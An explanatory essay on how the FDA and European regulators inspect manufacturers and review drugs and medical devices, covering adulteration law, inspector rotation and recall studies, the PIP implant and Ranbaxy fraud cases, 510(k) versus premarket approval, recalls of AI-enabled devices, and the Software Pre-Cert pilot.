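The FDA can take these steps without showing that anything is wrong with the product, because poor manufacturing controls are enough to make a drug legally adulterated, as at the Bloomington plant. According to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, calling a drug adulterated for this reason "does not mean that there is necessarily something wrong with the drug". The agency can still ask a court to authorize seizing the drug or to order the company to change its methods. A drug or device is also adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection.

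Under the adulteration rule, a company that cannot show it controlled production cannot lawfully sell what it made, so the company bears the uncertainty. If the government instead had to present a bad tablet as evidence, it would have to find one in a batch of millions, and a company with poor records would be harder to prosecute than one with good records.

The drawback is that officials may remove sound medicine from patients who need it. In its device manual, the FDA directs officials to weigh the danger of a shortage before they act. It also usually advises people already taking a drug from a non-compliant plant not to stop, since stopping could do more harm. That advice reflects the fact that a finding of adulteration, though strong evidence about the maker, is weak evidence about any one unit.

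### Certifying batches or staying in the plant

FDA officials have disagreed about whether inspection was the better tool. In the 1960s, when good manufacturing practice was new, the agency already certified batches of antibiotics before sale. *God, Motherhood and the Flag* (Junod 2004), a history drawn from interviews with former officials, recounts an argument in which one of them wanted to extend certification to every drug. His colleague Al Barnard told him he was "out of his mind". Barnard thought certification did no more than any other system to ensure a perfect drug supply. He wanted inspectors to stay in a plant long enough to learn how it worked and whether it could repeat its process consistently.

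The Intensified Drug Inspection Program grew out of that idea. Some of its inspections lasted nearly a year. A former official described the mission as staying until the company complied, or until inspectors determined that it couldn't and put it out of business. This was a sharp change from the 1950s, when an inspector who came back from a two-week trip without a seizure or two was suspected of misusing his time.

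Under the new rules, the agency also brought cases based on process alone. Gerald Vince, who coordinated the intensive programme, helped bring the first seizure of a drug for violations of manufacturing rules. Arthur Beebe, another official, helped develop the first case in which a court issued an injunction solely for such violations. The injunction stopped a company from distributing more than 160 drugs until it could show that it made them properly.

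Vince thought the intensive programme was right but overdone. He thought companies that had ignored basic controls needed the pressure, but inspectors also stayed on at companies that were already acceptable, looking for trivial faults. Paul Hile, a former associate commissioner, recognised another problem only in hindsight: the FDA had begun telling companies how to run their businesses instead of leaving them to work out what the law required, as it had before. Richard Williams, who left the agency for a drug company, liked strict enforcement because it bound his competitors too, but complained that many inspectors couldn't answer his questions about the rules.

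These are recollections, some recorded three decades later, and none measures whether drugs became safer. They also don't show whether an inspector who knows a plant well notices more of its faults or grows used to them.

### Whether inspection results predict recalls

Ball, Siemsen and Shah tested this on medical devices. They analysed 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006. Previous research on complacent inspectors had counted the violations they found. According to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball objected that fewer violations could also mean that a plant has improved. He considers recalls harder to manipulate.

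The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way of studying how long it takes for an event to happen. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among those still waiting for it. The model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline rate that can rise and fall over time, each *x* is a fact about the plant or the inspection, and each *β* is a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0.19 multiplies the hazard by e^0.19, or about 1.21. The facts included the inspection's classification, the investigator's previous visits to that plant, the plant's recent recalls, and the number and risk class of its products. Because a plant can have several recalls, the researchers used a version that keeps it in the data after each one.

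Inspection results predicted recalls. Before the model accounts for the investigator's history at the plant, a classification of "no action" was associated with a recall hazard about a third lower than "official action", and "voluntary action" with one about a quarter lower. But the results became less informative when the same investigator returned. The coefficients in the appendix imply that within about two further visits, the recall hazard after "no action" was hardly lower than after "official action".

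The hazard also rose when the same investigator returned to a plant, whatever the inspection's result. Compared with the first visit, it was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third. If 10% of plants had a recall in the year after a first visit, about 12% would have one after a second and 15% after a third. The figure for third visits is based on only 171 visits, compared with 1,285 for second visits.

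INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) quotes Siemsen's explanation that familiarity between managers and a returning investigator may let the plant relax its standards. The model cannot establish this because investigators were not assigned to plants at random. The same person may return most often to plants that are complicated, remote or already in trouble. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for recent recalls and the purpose of the visit, and in one check for fixed differences between investigators, but these adjustments cannot remove differences that the data don't capture.

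One result does favour the familiarity explanation. In about 73% of repeat visits, no other investigator had inspected the plant in between, and each of these visits was associated with a recall hazard about 22% higher. When another investigator had inspected the plant in between, a repeat visit was associated with a hazard about 40% lower. If repeat visits were merely a sign of a troubled plant, both kinds should have been associated with more recalls.

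Recalls are an imperfect measure as well. Nearly all are voluntary, according to The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, so a plant with many recalls may have worse products or more scrupulous managers. A bad inspection can also prompt a recall, so the inspection result may partly cause the recall it seems to predict. Only 80 of the 2,863 recalls were in Class I, the most serious kind. The study is good evidence that inspections are informative about ordinary quality problems, but it provides little evidence on whether they warn of the rarest and worst ones.

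INFORMS reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. The estimate assumes that familiarity is the cause. At that price, the FDA could test this assumption by rotating investigators at randomly chosen plants.

### An auditor that never examined the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. Under European law, such companies were inspected not by the government but by a "notified body", a private organisation that a government designates and the manufacturer pays. PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, assessed the company's quality system and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008,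 all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff removed the evidence before the auditors came. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the plant after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. Comparing PIP's invoices for approved gel with the number of implants it sold could have exposed the fraud earlier.

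Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checks of this kind would have revealed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the auditor's duties were. In February 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the auditor's role was to protect patients, but that national law determines when a negligent auditor must compensate them.

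This duty is narrow in cases of fraud, because a company that hides its unapproved silicone also hides the evidence that would oblige the auditor to look for it. The EU's new medical device regulation, adopted later in 2017, went further by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of sampled products. For the riskiest devices, it also provided for checks that the amount of material bought matched the number of devices made.

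The FDA's arrangement with private auditors has some of the same weaknesses, because the manufacturer chooses to take part and the audit replaces a routine government inspection. As safeguards, auditors must report fraud or a public health threat to the participating regulators within five working days, and the FDA can still inspect any of these companies if it has cause.

### False records at Ranbaxy

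Reading more records would not have been enough at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, because some of the records were false. Drug companies store samples under controlled conditions and test them at set intervals, often months apart, to show how long a medicine lasts. Ranbaxy reported testing samples on dates when it had not tested them. It sometimes ran tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. It also refrigerated samples before testing them, which can make a drug seem more stable than it is.

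An inspector who checked only that the company had followed its schedule would be satisfied by a neat table of results at three, six and nine months. Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy executive, had catalogued false data in an internal review, and in 2005 he reported what he knew to the FDA. The agency inspected two Indian plants in 2006 and barred imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008. In 2013 the company's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay a total of $500 million.

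The false stability results were evidence about the product, and the FDA relied on them to judge how long the drugs would last. Testing such evidence meant examining the process that had produced it: when the instrument ran, who used it, and where the samples had been.

### Surprise, rotation, raw data and samples

Each of these cases suggests a different way to strengthen an inspection, and none of the remedies would have worked in all of them.

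An unannounced inspection might have caught PIP with the wrong silicone on its premises. It would have helped less at Ranbaxy, where the false entries were already in the files. Advance notice gives a company time to assemble its experts and, abroad, to translate documents, but it is most useful to a company with something to hide. In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants, which had often been given weeks to prepare.

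Rotating investigators brings in someone who has not come to accept a plant's habits or explanations, but it loses what the last investigator learned. Ball, Siemsen and Shah suggest letting investigators return, but never for two inspections in a row. This keeps some of their knowledge and fits the data better than a ban on all repeat visits.

Original data are the best defence against invented summaries. An investigator can ask for the file an instrument created, with its time stamps and any deleted runs, and compare it with the report. An auditor who sees only an AI developer's table of test scores can likewise ask for the original records. Checking them takes time and expertise. In an interview that Junod quotes, Vince admitted that he had known next to nothing about assessing the automated laboratory instruments that arrived in the 1960s, so he and his colleagues took laboratory analysts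 along on some inspections. The agency then largely neglected the practice of bringing analysts for twenty years.

Testing samples of the implants would have exposed PIP, because the fault was in a large share of them and a chemist could identify the wrong gel. Testing works best if the investigator picks the samples from a warehouse or a hospital shelf instead of accepting what the company offers. It is a poor way to find rare defects, and a laboratory can miss even a common one if it runs the wrong test, as the heparin contamination showed.

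A regulator with a limited budget should therefore first consider what the maker could gain by cheating and how it would cheat. If the maker might use a cheaper ingredient, checking invoices and testing a few samples is good value. If it might report better results than the tests gave, the money is better spent on examining the original data and protecting whistleblowers like Thakur.

### Licensing the plant as well as the product

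For most of the twentieth century, biological medicines needed a licence for the plant that made them as well as one for the product. In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died after receiving diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of a horse that had tetanus. Junod notes that Congress responded in 1902 by licensing each establishment that made biological products, to protect the public from contaminated serums and vaccines. A 1944 law made explicit that both the establishment and the product had to meet federal standards.

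The reason was that nobody could fully describe what was in the vial. A chemist could identify aspirin and measure its purity, but a serum or vaccine came from living things and contained a mixture of large molecules that varied from batch to batch. Makers often had to judge its strength by its effect on animals. Two plants following the same recipe could produce materials that passed the same tests but behaved differently in patients. People in the field summed this up as "the process is the product." If tests could not show that two materials were the same, the safest course was to keep using the plant and method that had produced the version known to work.

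This made changing the manufacturing process expensive, because a company that improved its method or moved to a larger plant might need new clinical trials to show that it was still making the same medicine. Companies therefore had reason to build a full-scale plant before they knew whether the product would succeed.

By the 1990s, makers could produce many biological medicines from genetically engineered cells, purify them thoroughly and analyse their structure in detail. In 1996 the FDA dropped the separate establishment licence for several kinds of biotechnology product, including therapeutic monoclonal antibodies, engineered proteins that bind to a chosen target. It also explained how companies could use laboratory comparisons, with further studies if necessary, to show that a manufacturing change had not altered a medicine, so they did not always need a new clinical trial. In 1997 Congress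 replaced the separate product and establishment licences with a single licence for each biological product. The plant still had to pass inspection, but its exact equipment and layout mattered less because laboratory tests could detect more of the differences they might cause in the medicine.

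## Reviewing a product before it is sold

Better laboratory tests let the FDA rely less on the plant that made a biological medicine and more on the medicine itself. With a medical device, how closely reviewers examine the product depends first on what the maker intends it to do. For example, a hospital bedside pump that delivers medicine into a vein is a Class II device. A pump implanted under the skin of the abdomen to deliver painkiller into the fluid around the spinal cord is Class III, though its mechanism may be similar.

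A device's class depends on how large its risk is and on what officials know about controlling it. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device belongs in Class II if the general rules for all devices are not enough but the agency knows enough to write special controls for it, such as performance standards or patient registries. If the agency doesn't know enough to write them, and the device sustains life or could cause unreasonable harm, the device goes into Class III. Premarket approval (PMA) is therefore mainly for dangerous products that nobody can yet make safe by writing rules for the whole type.

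A new device goes into Class III unless its maker shows that it matches a device already in a lower class or persuades the FDA to create a new category for it.

### Is it like an earlier device?

The maker of the bedside pump picks an older pump as the *predicate*, the device the new pump will be compared with, and files a 510(k) at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. The reviewer first checks that both pumps have the same intended use. A pump for patients to run at home might fail this check if the older one was only for nurses. The reviewer then compares the technology. If the new pump has a different motor or new software, the maker has to show that the change raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and that the new pump is at least as safe and effective as the old one.

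Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tests of whether the pump delivers the right dose, how long its battery lasts and whether the alarm sounds when the tube is blocked. The maker usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The FDA doesn't inspect the factory first either, and the maker can start selling the pump as soon as it has clearance.

If no suitable predicate exists, the maker can use the De Novo route, either directly or after failing a 510(k). The reviewer must then judge the device on its own merits, deciding whether general and special controls would make it reasonably safe and effective and whether its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* gives a target of 150 days for the decision, excluding time spent waiting for missing information from the maker. If FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III and the maker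 can't sell it. If FDA grants it, rivals can use the device as a predicate, as FDA (2021) records for a KCI USA unit that applies suction to closed surgical wounds.

### Is it safe and effective?

The company with the implanted pump needs much more evidence before it can apply. Its engineers test whether parts crack from fatigue and whether the materials irritate tissue, often in animals as well as on the bench. Doctors then implant the pump in patients as part of a clinical trial.

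According to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, staff have 45 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. Specialists then examine the engineering, animal and clinical evidence, and the agency audits the clinical data. The audit is meant to catch cases like MER/29, a cholesterol drug whose maker submitted falsified laboratory results. If a device is the first of its kind, the FDA generally also asks a panel of outside experts to discuss the evidence at a public meeting and make a recommendation, which the agency can reject.

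Other staff review how the company will make the pump. Under FDA's *The Review and Inspection of Premarket Approval Application Manufacturing Information and Operations* (2008), they check when investigators last visited the plant, what the investigators found, and whether the plant was making something similar. If the staff decide to inspect, the guidance allows 45 days for a plant in the United States and 60 for one abroad.

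The FDA aims to decide within 180 days, or 320 if a panel meets, though major new data can extend the review. It can approve the pump, refuse it, or send one of two letters without making a final decision. An "approvable" letter lists what the company still has to do, such as pass an inspection, while a "not approvable" letter describes more serious gaps. The FDA can attach conditions to approval, including a further study of patients, training for surgeons and limits on who may prescribe the device. The company also has to report injuries and seek permission for later changes that affect safety.

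Only about 2% of reviewed devices reach the market through a PMA or its variant for rare conditions, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. The rest go through the 510(k) process.

### How a chain of comparisons carries a flaw forward

The predicate for a new pump may have reached the market by comparison with an older one. FDA's *Find a Predicate Device* allows this, and the first device in the chain may have been on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress introduced the system. Nobody had to prove that device safe and effective to sell it. If it has an unnoticed flaw, a faithful copy will have the flaw too, and the reviewer can still correctly find the two equivalent.

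Small differences also add up. Suppose the tests can't detect an increase of 10% or less in the failure rate. Ten successive versions of a device could each pass the comparison with the one before, yet the last could fail 2.6 times as often as the original (1.1¹⁰). Critics use the term *predicate creep* for gradual changes in materials, power sources or the parts of the body treated. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists surgical meshes and metal-on-metal hips among the failures that others have traced to it. One such hip, the DePuy ASR, reached the US market by comparison with older hips, without a clinical trial. Its metal ball and cup shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and DePuy recalled it in 2010.

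The public can find little evidence about the surgical meshes at the start of such chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before 1976. For six others, the summary that should be in the FDA's public database was missing. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned bench tests but gave no results, and none presented clinical data. The FDA may have seen evidence that it did not publish, but surgeons choosing a mesh would not have had access to it.

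Many recalled devices also had predicates that were themselves recalled. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites a study of devices with Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Researchers could trace the predicates of 127 devices, and 44.1% of these had a predicate that also had a Class I recall. This doesn't prove that the devices inherited faults from their predicates, since the two recalls may have had different causes, and some types of device are recalled often whatever their predicates.

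In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended phasing out the 510(k) process. *From Registry to Reality* says it did so because the process could not assure safety and effectiveness. Shapiro defends the process as the right approach for most devices. A long, well-recorded history is good evidence about a pump, and ten years of hospital use can reveal more than a trial of 200 patients. But the comparison depends on that history, and a predicate that went on sale last year has hardly any. The FDA drafted guidance in 2023 on choosing better predicates and on when to require clinical data, but had not finalized it by August 2025, according to Healthcare Dive.

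### Recalls after the strictest review

A PMA avoids the problem of inherited flaws, but many approved devices still have serious faults. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had undergone a serious recall, and 20 (10.4%) had undergone at least one Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years.

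The researchers attributed 71.7% of the recalls to premarket causes and 10.6% to postmarket ones. Design or selection was the largest single group, at 37.2%. This fits the older FDA figures, in which design accounted for nearly half of recalls. Reviewers could not necessarily have caught all the problems with premarket causes, because a flaw such as a wire that breaks after four years of bending may not be visible when they read the file.

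Few facts known at approval predicted which devices would be recalled, but Craven (2026) lists the exceptions in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. Among devices that support or sustain life, 23.3% had a Class I recall, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Class I recall rates also varied with the design of the main trial. They were 33.3% for devices whose trial had no control group, 12.4% for those compared with patients from another time, and 6.3% for those with a control group treated at the same time. This pattern favours stronger trials, but it is based on only 20 devices with Class I recalls.

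Mooghali and colleagues conclude that premarket evaluation alone is a limited guide to later safety. They are right about the devices that got through, and the study shows how much risk remains after approval. But it can't show how much risk the review removed, because every device in it had FDA approval. If reviewers turned away 20 implants that would have killed people, the data would not include them. Good reviewing could also make recalls harder to predict. If reviewers demand more evidence whenever a device looks risky, the devices they approve may be about equally safe, and the warning signs will no longer separate good ones from bad.

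### Why PMA devices have more recalls

In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that devices with premarket approval (PMA) had a higher risk of recall than 510(k) devices, the opposite of what they had expected. They followed all 28,556 devices that reached the US market through either route from 2008 to 2017, tracking recalls to the end of 2019. Only 310 of the devices had a PMA.

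| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for PMA devices as for 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times as high for Class I recalls. Earlier researchers had reported that 510(k) devices were riskier, in some cases because they counted recalls without adjusting for the larger number of 510(k) devices. 510(k) devices also accounted for about 97% of the recalls in Dubin's data.

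The FDA sends the most dangerous devices to its strictest review, the PMA, so a higher recall rate among PMA devices does not show that a PMA makes a device worse. Patients in intensive care similarly die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they were sicker to begin with. A fault in a pacemaker is also more likely to count as Class I than the same fault in a powered wheelchair. The FDA also requires studies after approval more often for PMA devices, so someone is more likely to find their faults.

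The FDA's record-keeping widens the gap further. When a maker significantly changes a 510(k) device, it files a new 510(k), which Dubin and colleagues counted as a new device. A change to a PMA device is filed as a supplement to the original approval, and the FDA records any recall under the original number. Studies have found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device. A device with ten versions, each with an independent 3% chance of recall, would appear as ten devices with a 3% risk each under 510(k), but as one device with a 26% risk (1 − 0.97¹⁰) under a PMA.

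To measure the effect of the stricter review, researchers would need to compare similar devices that went through different reviews, such as devices just on either side of a rule's cutoff. Dubin compares pacemakers with wheelchairs, which are too different to show this effect. Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm. The recall of the ASR hip was only Class II, and Bayer withdrew Essure, a birth-control implant, without a formal recall.

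### Heart devices and medical AI

Healio's *Premarket research not conducted for many CV devices* (2024) reports that Claudia See and colleagues found 137 Class I recalls, the most serious kind, affecting 157 cardiovascular devices from 2013 to 2022. Only 19.1% of the devices had gone through clinical testing before sale. The share was 85% for devices with an original PMA, 24% for later versions approved by supplement and 6.2% for devices with 510(k) clearance. Four-fifths of the trials used a surrogate as their main measure, such as a scan result that stands in for what patients care about.

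Because the study includes only recalled devices, it can't show that testing prevents recalls. Most 510(k) devices have no clinical trial, so 6.2% may be no lower than the figure for devices that never had a problem. In an editorial on the study, the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel argued for treating devices more like drugs. He noted that a company with a new statin can't skip trials by pointing to an older statin, whereas a company with a copycat device usually can. The comparison is fair for an implant that interacts unpredictably with the body, but less fair for a bedside pump, because engineers can measure a pump's flow far more easily than they can predict how a new molecule will affect the liver.

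AI-enabled medical devices offer a better test, because some had clinical validation before sale and many did not. Most read medical images. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recall events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

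Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The raw figures look similar to Lee's. Recalls affected 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose documents didn't say. But when the researchers adjusted for more than 30 other factors, missing information about clinical studies raised the estimated hazard of recall by only 39%. The 95% interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight reduction in risk to more than a tripling. Hardware was a much clearer risk factor. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone programs.

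The adjustment may have hidden part of the effect. Ren's model controlled for whether users had reported problems with the device. If skipping a clinical study leads to more such problems, and those problems lead to recalls, then controlling for them removes some of the effect of the missing study from the estimate. The two teams also drew on the same FDA list, so their results are not independent. Together, the results moderately support the view that clinical testing prevents recalls of medical AI, but they don't give a reliable figure for how many it prevents.

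### Approved first in Europe or in the United States

For years, many devices went on sale in Europe well before the FDA allowed them, so researchers could compare a looser review with a stricter one. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, tracked 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe from 2005 to 2010. Of the 232 approved first or only in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjustment for factors such as device type and company size, the hazard of an alert or recall was 2.9 times as high for the European group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

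The difference between the two reviews depended on the device. In Europe, the maker of a high-risk device had to show a notified body, a private auditor like the one that missed the silicone in PIP's breast implants, that the device was safe and performed as intended. The maker could often rely on data about a similar product. The FDA also wanted evidence that the device benefited patients. For a plug that closes a small hole in the heart, European approval required evidence that the plug closed the hole, while the FDA wanted evidence on whether it prevented strokes.

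For devices that could use the 510(k) route in the United States, the difference was much smaller. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the median gap between the two approvals as 36.3 months for a new PMA and one month for a 510(k). About 40% of the devices approved in both the EU and the United States used a 510(k), so Hwang's figure averages over large and small differences in evidence.

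Outsiders could not see exactly what the notified bodies had accepted, so Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, used Austrian assessments written soon after European approval as a stand-in. Device makers also disclosed little. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes researchers who asked the makers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain for information, including the clinical data behind their approval, and received it for only four.

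This secrecy also made recall rates hard to compare. BCG's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011), an industry study, notes that Europe published no count of approved devices, so nobody could calculate what share had been recalled. Hwang and colleagues instead built their list from company announcements, which favours high-profile products. Companies may also have taken their least mature designs to Europe first because approval was easier there, so some of the extra recalls may reflect the devices rather than the review. Even so, this comparison is better evidence for strict review than Dubin's is against it, because it compares much more similar devices.

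Europe tightened its medical device rules in 2017 but may now loosen them. According to *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose*, proposed changes would encourage makers of high-risk devices to rely on data from similar devices, and some new implants could reach patients with no clinical evidence of their own.

### What review costs

The 36-month gap is the most obvious drawback. Reading the application need account for little of it, since the FDA aims to finish even a panel review in 320 days. Most of the gap probably came from running trials that Europe didn't require. The delay was also not universal, since the FDA approved the orthopaedic devices in Hwang's data faster than Europe did (OrthoBuzz, 2016).

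Whether a delay is worth it depends on how long a bad device would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose nine out of ten new heart devices would each save 20 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 100 people a year. During a three-year wait for trials of all ten, 540 people would die whom the good devices would have saved. Assuming the trials catch the bad device, waiting saves lives overall only if doctors would otherwise take more than about five and a half years to notice the deaths. A device that kills suddenly and visibly might not justify the wait, but one that slightly raises the number of heart attacks could go unnoticed for much longer.

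Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors hardly use some newly approved devices until trial results arrive, so early approval helps fewer patients than it seems. That weakens the complaint about delay, but also the case for a legal barrier, because cautious doctors already protect some of the patients the barrier would protect. Hwang thought the FDA could move faster on devices with strong early evidence of a large benefit.

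False reassurance is harder to measure. A patient may take FDA approval to mean that a device has passed a rigorous trial, but Dubin and colleagues cite a review that found only 27% of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomised and 14% were blinded. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that between 20% and 51% of premarket studies of high-risk cardiovascular devices remained unpublished. Approval can also limit patients' ability to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law suits over the safety of devices with premarket approval, reasoning that the FDA had already weighed their safety.

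The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each PMA, which helps, and can require more studies after approval, but those studies often run late. Among the recalled heart devices in See's data, 22 had to have a study after approval, and 14 of those studies had reporting delays. The FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992, and it relies heavily on makers to find faults once devices are in use. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, counts 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and the maker identified the problem in 96% of them.

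### What a short trial on few patients leaves out

The main trials of the devices in Mooghali's study lasted a median of six to nine months. A trial of that length would miss a part that wears out after three years, however many patients it enrolled. Bench tests can fill some of the gap. A machine can open and close a heart valve 200 million times, equal to about five years of heartbeats, in much less than five years. But bench tests reveal only the kinds of wear that engineers thought to simulate, and they can't show how a patient's immune system would react to the valve.

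Harms that look like ordinary illness are hard to detect even when they appear quickly. If a device causes a strange new injury, one case may be enough to reveal the problem. If it causes heart attacks in people who already have heart disease, the trial has to show that the rate went up. The table gives roughly how many patients a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in the rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

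| Rate without the device | Rate with it | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,000 |

A trial with 150 patients in each group could easily miss even the first of these. If the device then went into 100,000 people, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks.

Trials also tend to take place in good hospitals, with trained staff and patients who have few other illnesses. After approval, tired nurses and less practised surgeons use the same device on patients who would have been excluded from the trial. For 31 of the AI-enabled devices, Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems, including people not using the software as the maker expected. Makers had recalled 12 of those 31 devices.

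## Letting a trusted maker release or change a product without full review

Premarket review fits software badly. A maker can fix a software fault within days, but the device law that the FDA enforces dates from 1976, when changing a device usually meant changing a production line. In July 2017 the agency began a pilot to test whether it could examine a software company closely once and then examine each of its products less. Nine companies took part. The pilot's final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes the companies the agency wanted as having "a robust culture of quality and organizational excellence".

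### Appraising the company

*FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) describes the scheme's four steps. The FDA would appraise the company, decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and track how the product performed in use. The agency hoped to eventually let appraised companies put lower-risk software straight on the market.

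An appraisal took three or four days, at the company's offices or at FDA headquarters. The FDA team included at least a software expert, a clinical expert, a premarket reviewer, a compliance expert and someone who understood business operations. The team asked staff to show how they worked on a chosen product, which measurements they relied on and what decisions they had based on those measurements, whereas an ordinary inspector checks whether a company followed its procedures.

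From these visits and other sources, the FDA gathered 250 possible measurements in nine groups, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version). The agency learned more from measurements tracked over time than from written procedures alone. Some companies could show only that they had followed a documented process, while more mature ones could point to a measurement that had led them to change a device.

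The argument for the scheme was that much of an application describes the company rather than the product. If a company tests all its software the same way, reviewers gain little from rereading the description for every device.

### Testing the idea on old and new applications

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes two kinds of test that the agency planned. In the retrospective tests, staff extracted only the product-specific parts of applications that the agency had already reviewed. Experienced reviewers received these parts with a summary of an appraisal and reported whether they could have reached a decision.

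In mid-2019 the FDA reported that they generally could. Its final report was less favourable, finding that high-level summaries had raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. The agency concluded that reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company was precertified, with no further questions expected, or a detailed report. Lenz points out that writing the detailed report could be as much work as preparing the documents it was meant to replace.

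A design flaw also kept the tests from showing whether a company that does well in an appraisal makes safer products. The summary was a mock-up that staff had put together from visits to the pilot companies and public comments, not an appraisal of the company behind the application. Reviewers could judge only whether that kind of information would be enough for them.

The side-by-side tests were better designed. The FDA would appraise a real company, which would then file the usual full application. Staff would assemble a shortened package from the appraisal and parts of the application, and a separate team would try to reach a decision using only that package. The team could ask for anything missing, and each request would identify something the appraisal had failed to supply. The official decision would still come from the ordinary review, so no patient's safety would depend on the experiment.

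The FDA's planned test of success was the weak point. The agency would consider the model confirmed once the framework stopped changing from one application to the next, but a framework can stop changing without being accurate.

### Why the pilot settled so little

Several of the obstacles were legal. Under US paperwork law, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, so the FDA kept the pilot to nine participants. It also limited formal use of the scheme to the De Novo route, for devices with no predecessor, which left few products to test. When the FDA classifies a device through De Novo, it sets special controls that also bind later devices claiming to be equivalent, so controls built around the pilot would have applied to rivals that had never joined it.

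The FDA could not demand information that the law did not already require. The companies volunteered a good deal of information, but the agency had trouble making it comparable. The agency had also begun the appraisals without first settling its criteria, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. In September 2022 it ended the pilot and said the approach would need new legislation.

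The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace review of the product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency also wasn't ready to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. This makes sense, since a company can test its software carefully and still have an app that misses strokes. Lenz suggests that the FDA may have confirmed the need for premarket review of Class II devices, even from companies that exceed the usual manufacturing standards.

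That reading goes further than the evidence, because the pilot didn't show whether a regulator can safely review a good company's products less. The final report includes no count of how often the short and full reviews agreed, and no comparison of later failures between appraised companies and others. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* had already noted that the agency left unclear how many and what kind of companies were in the tests.

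Nine companies almost certainly had too few devices to provide the missing comparison between highly rated companies and others. When researchers checked AI-enabled devices against FDA recall records, they found that about 6% had been recalled. If highly rated companies had half that rate, a study would need about 750 of their devices and 750 from other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

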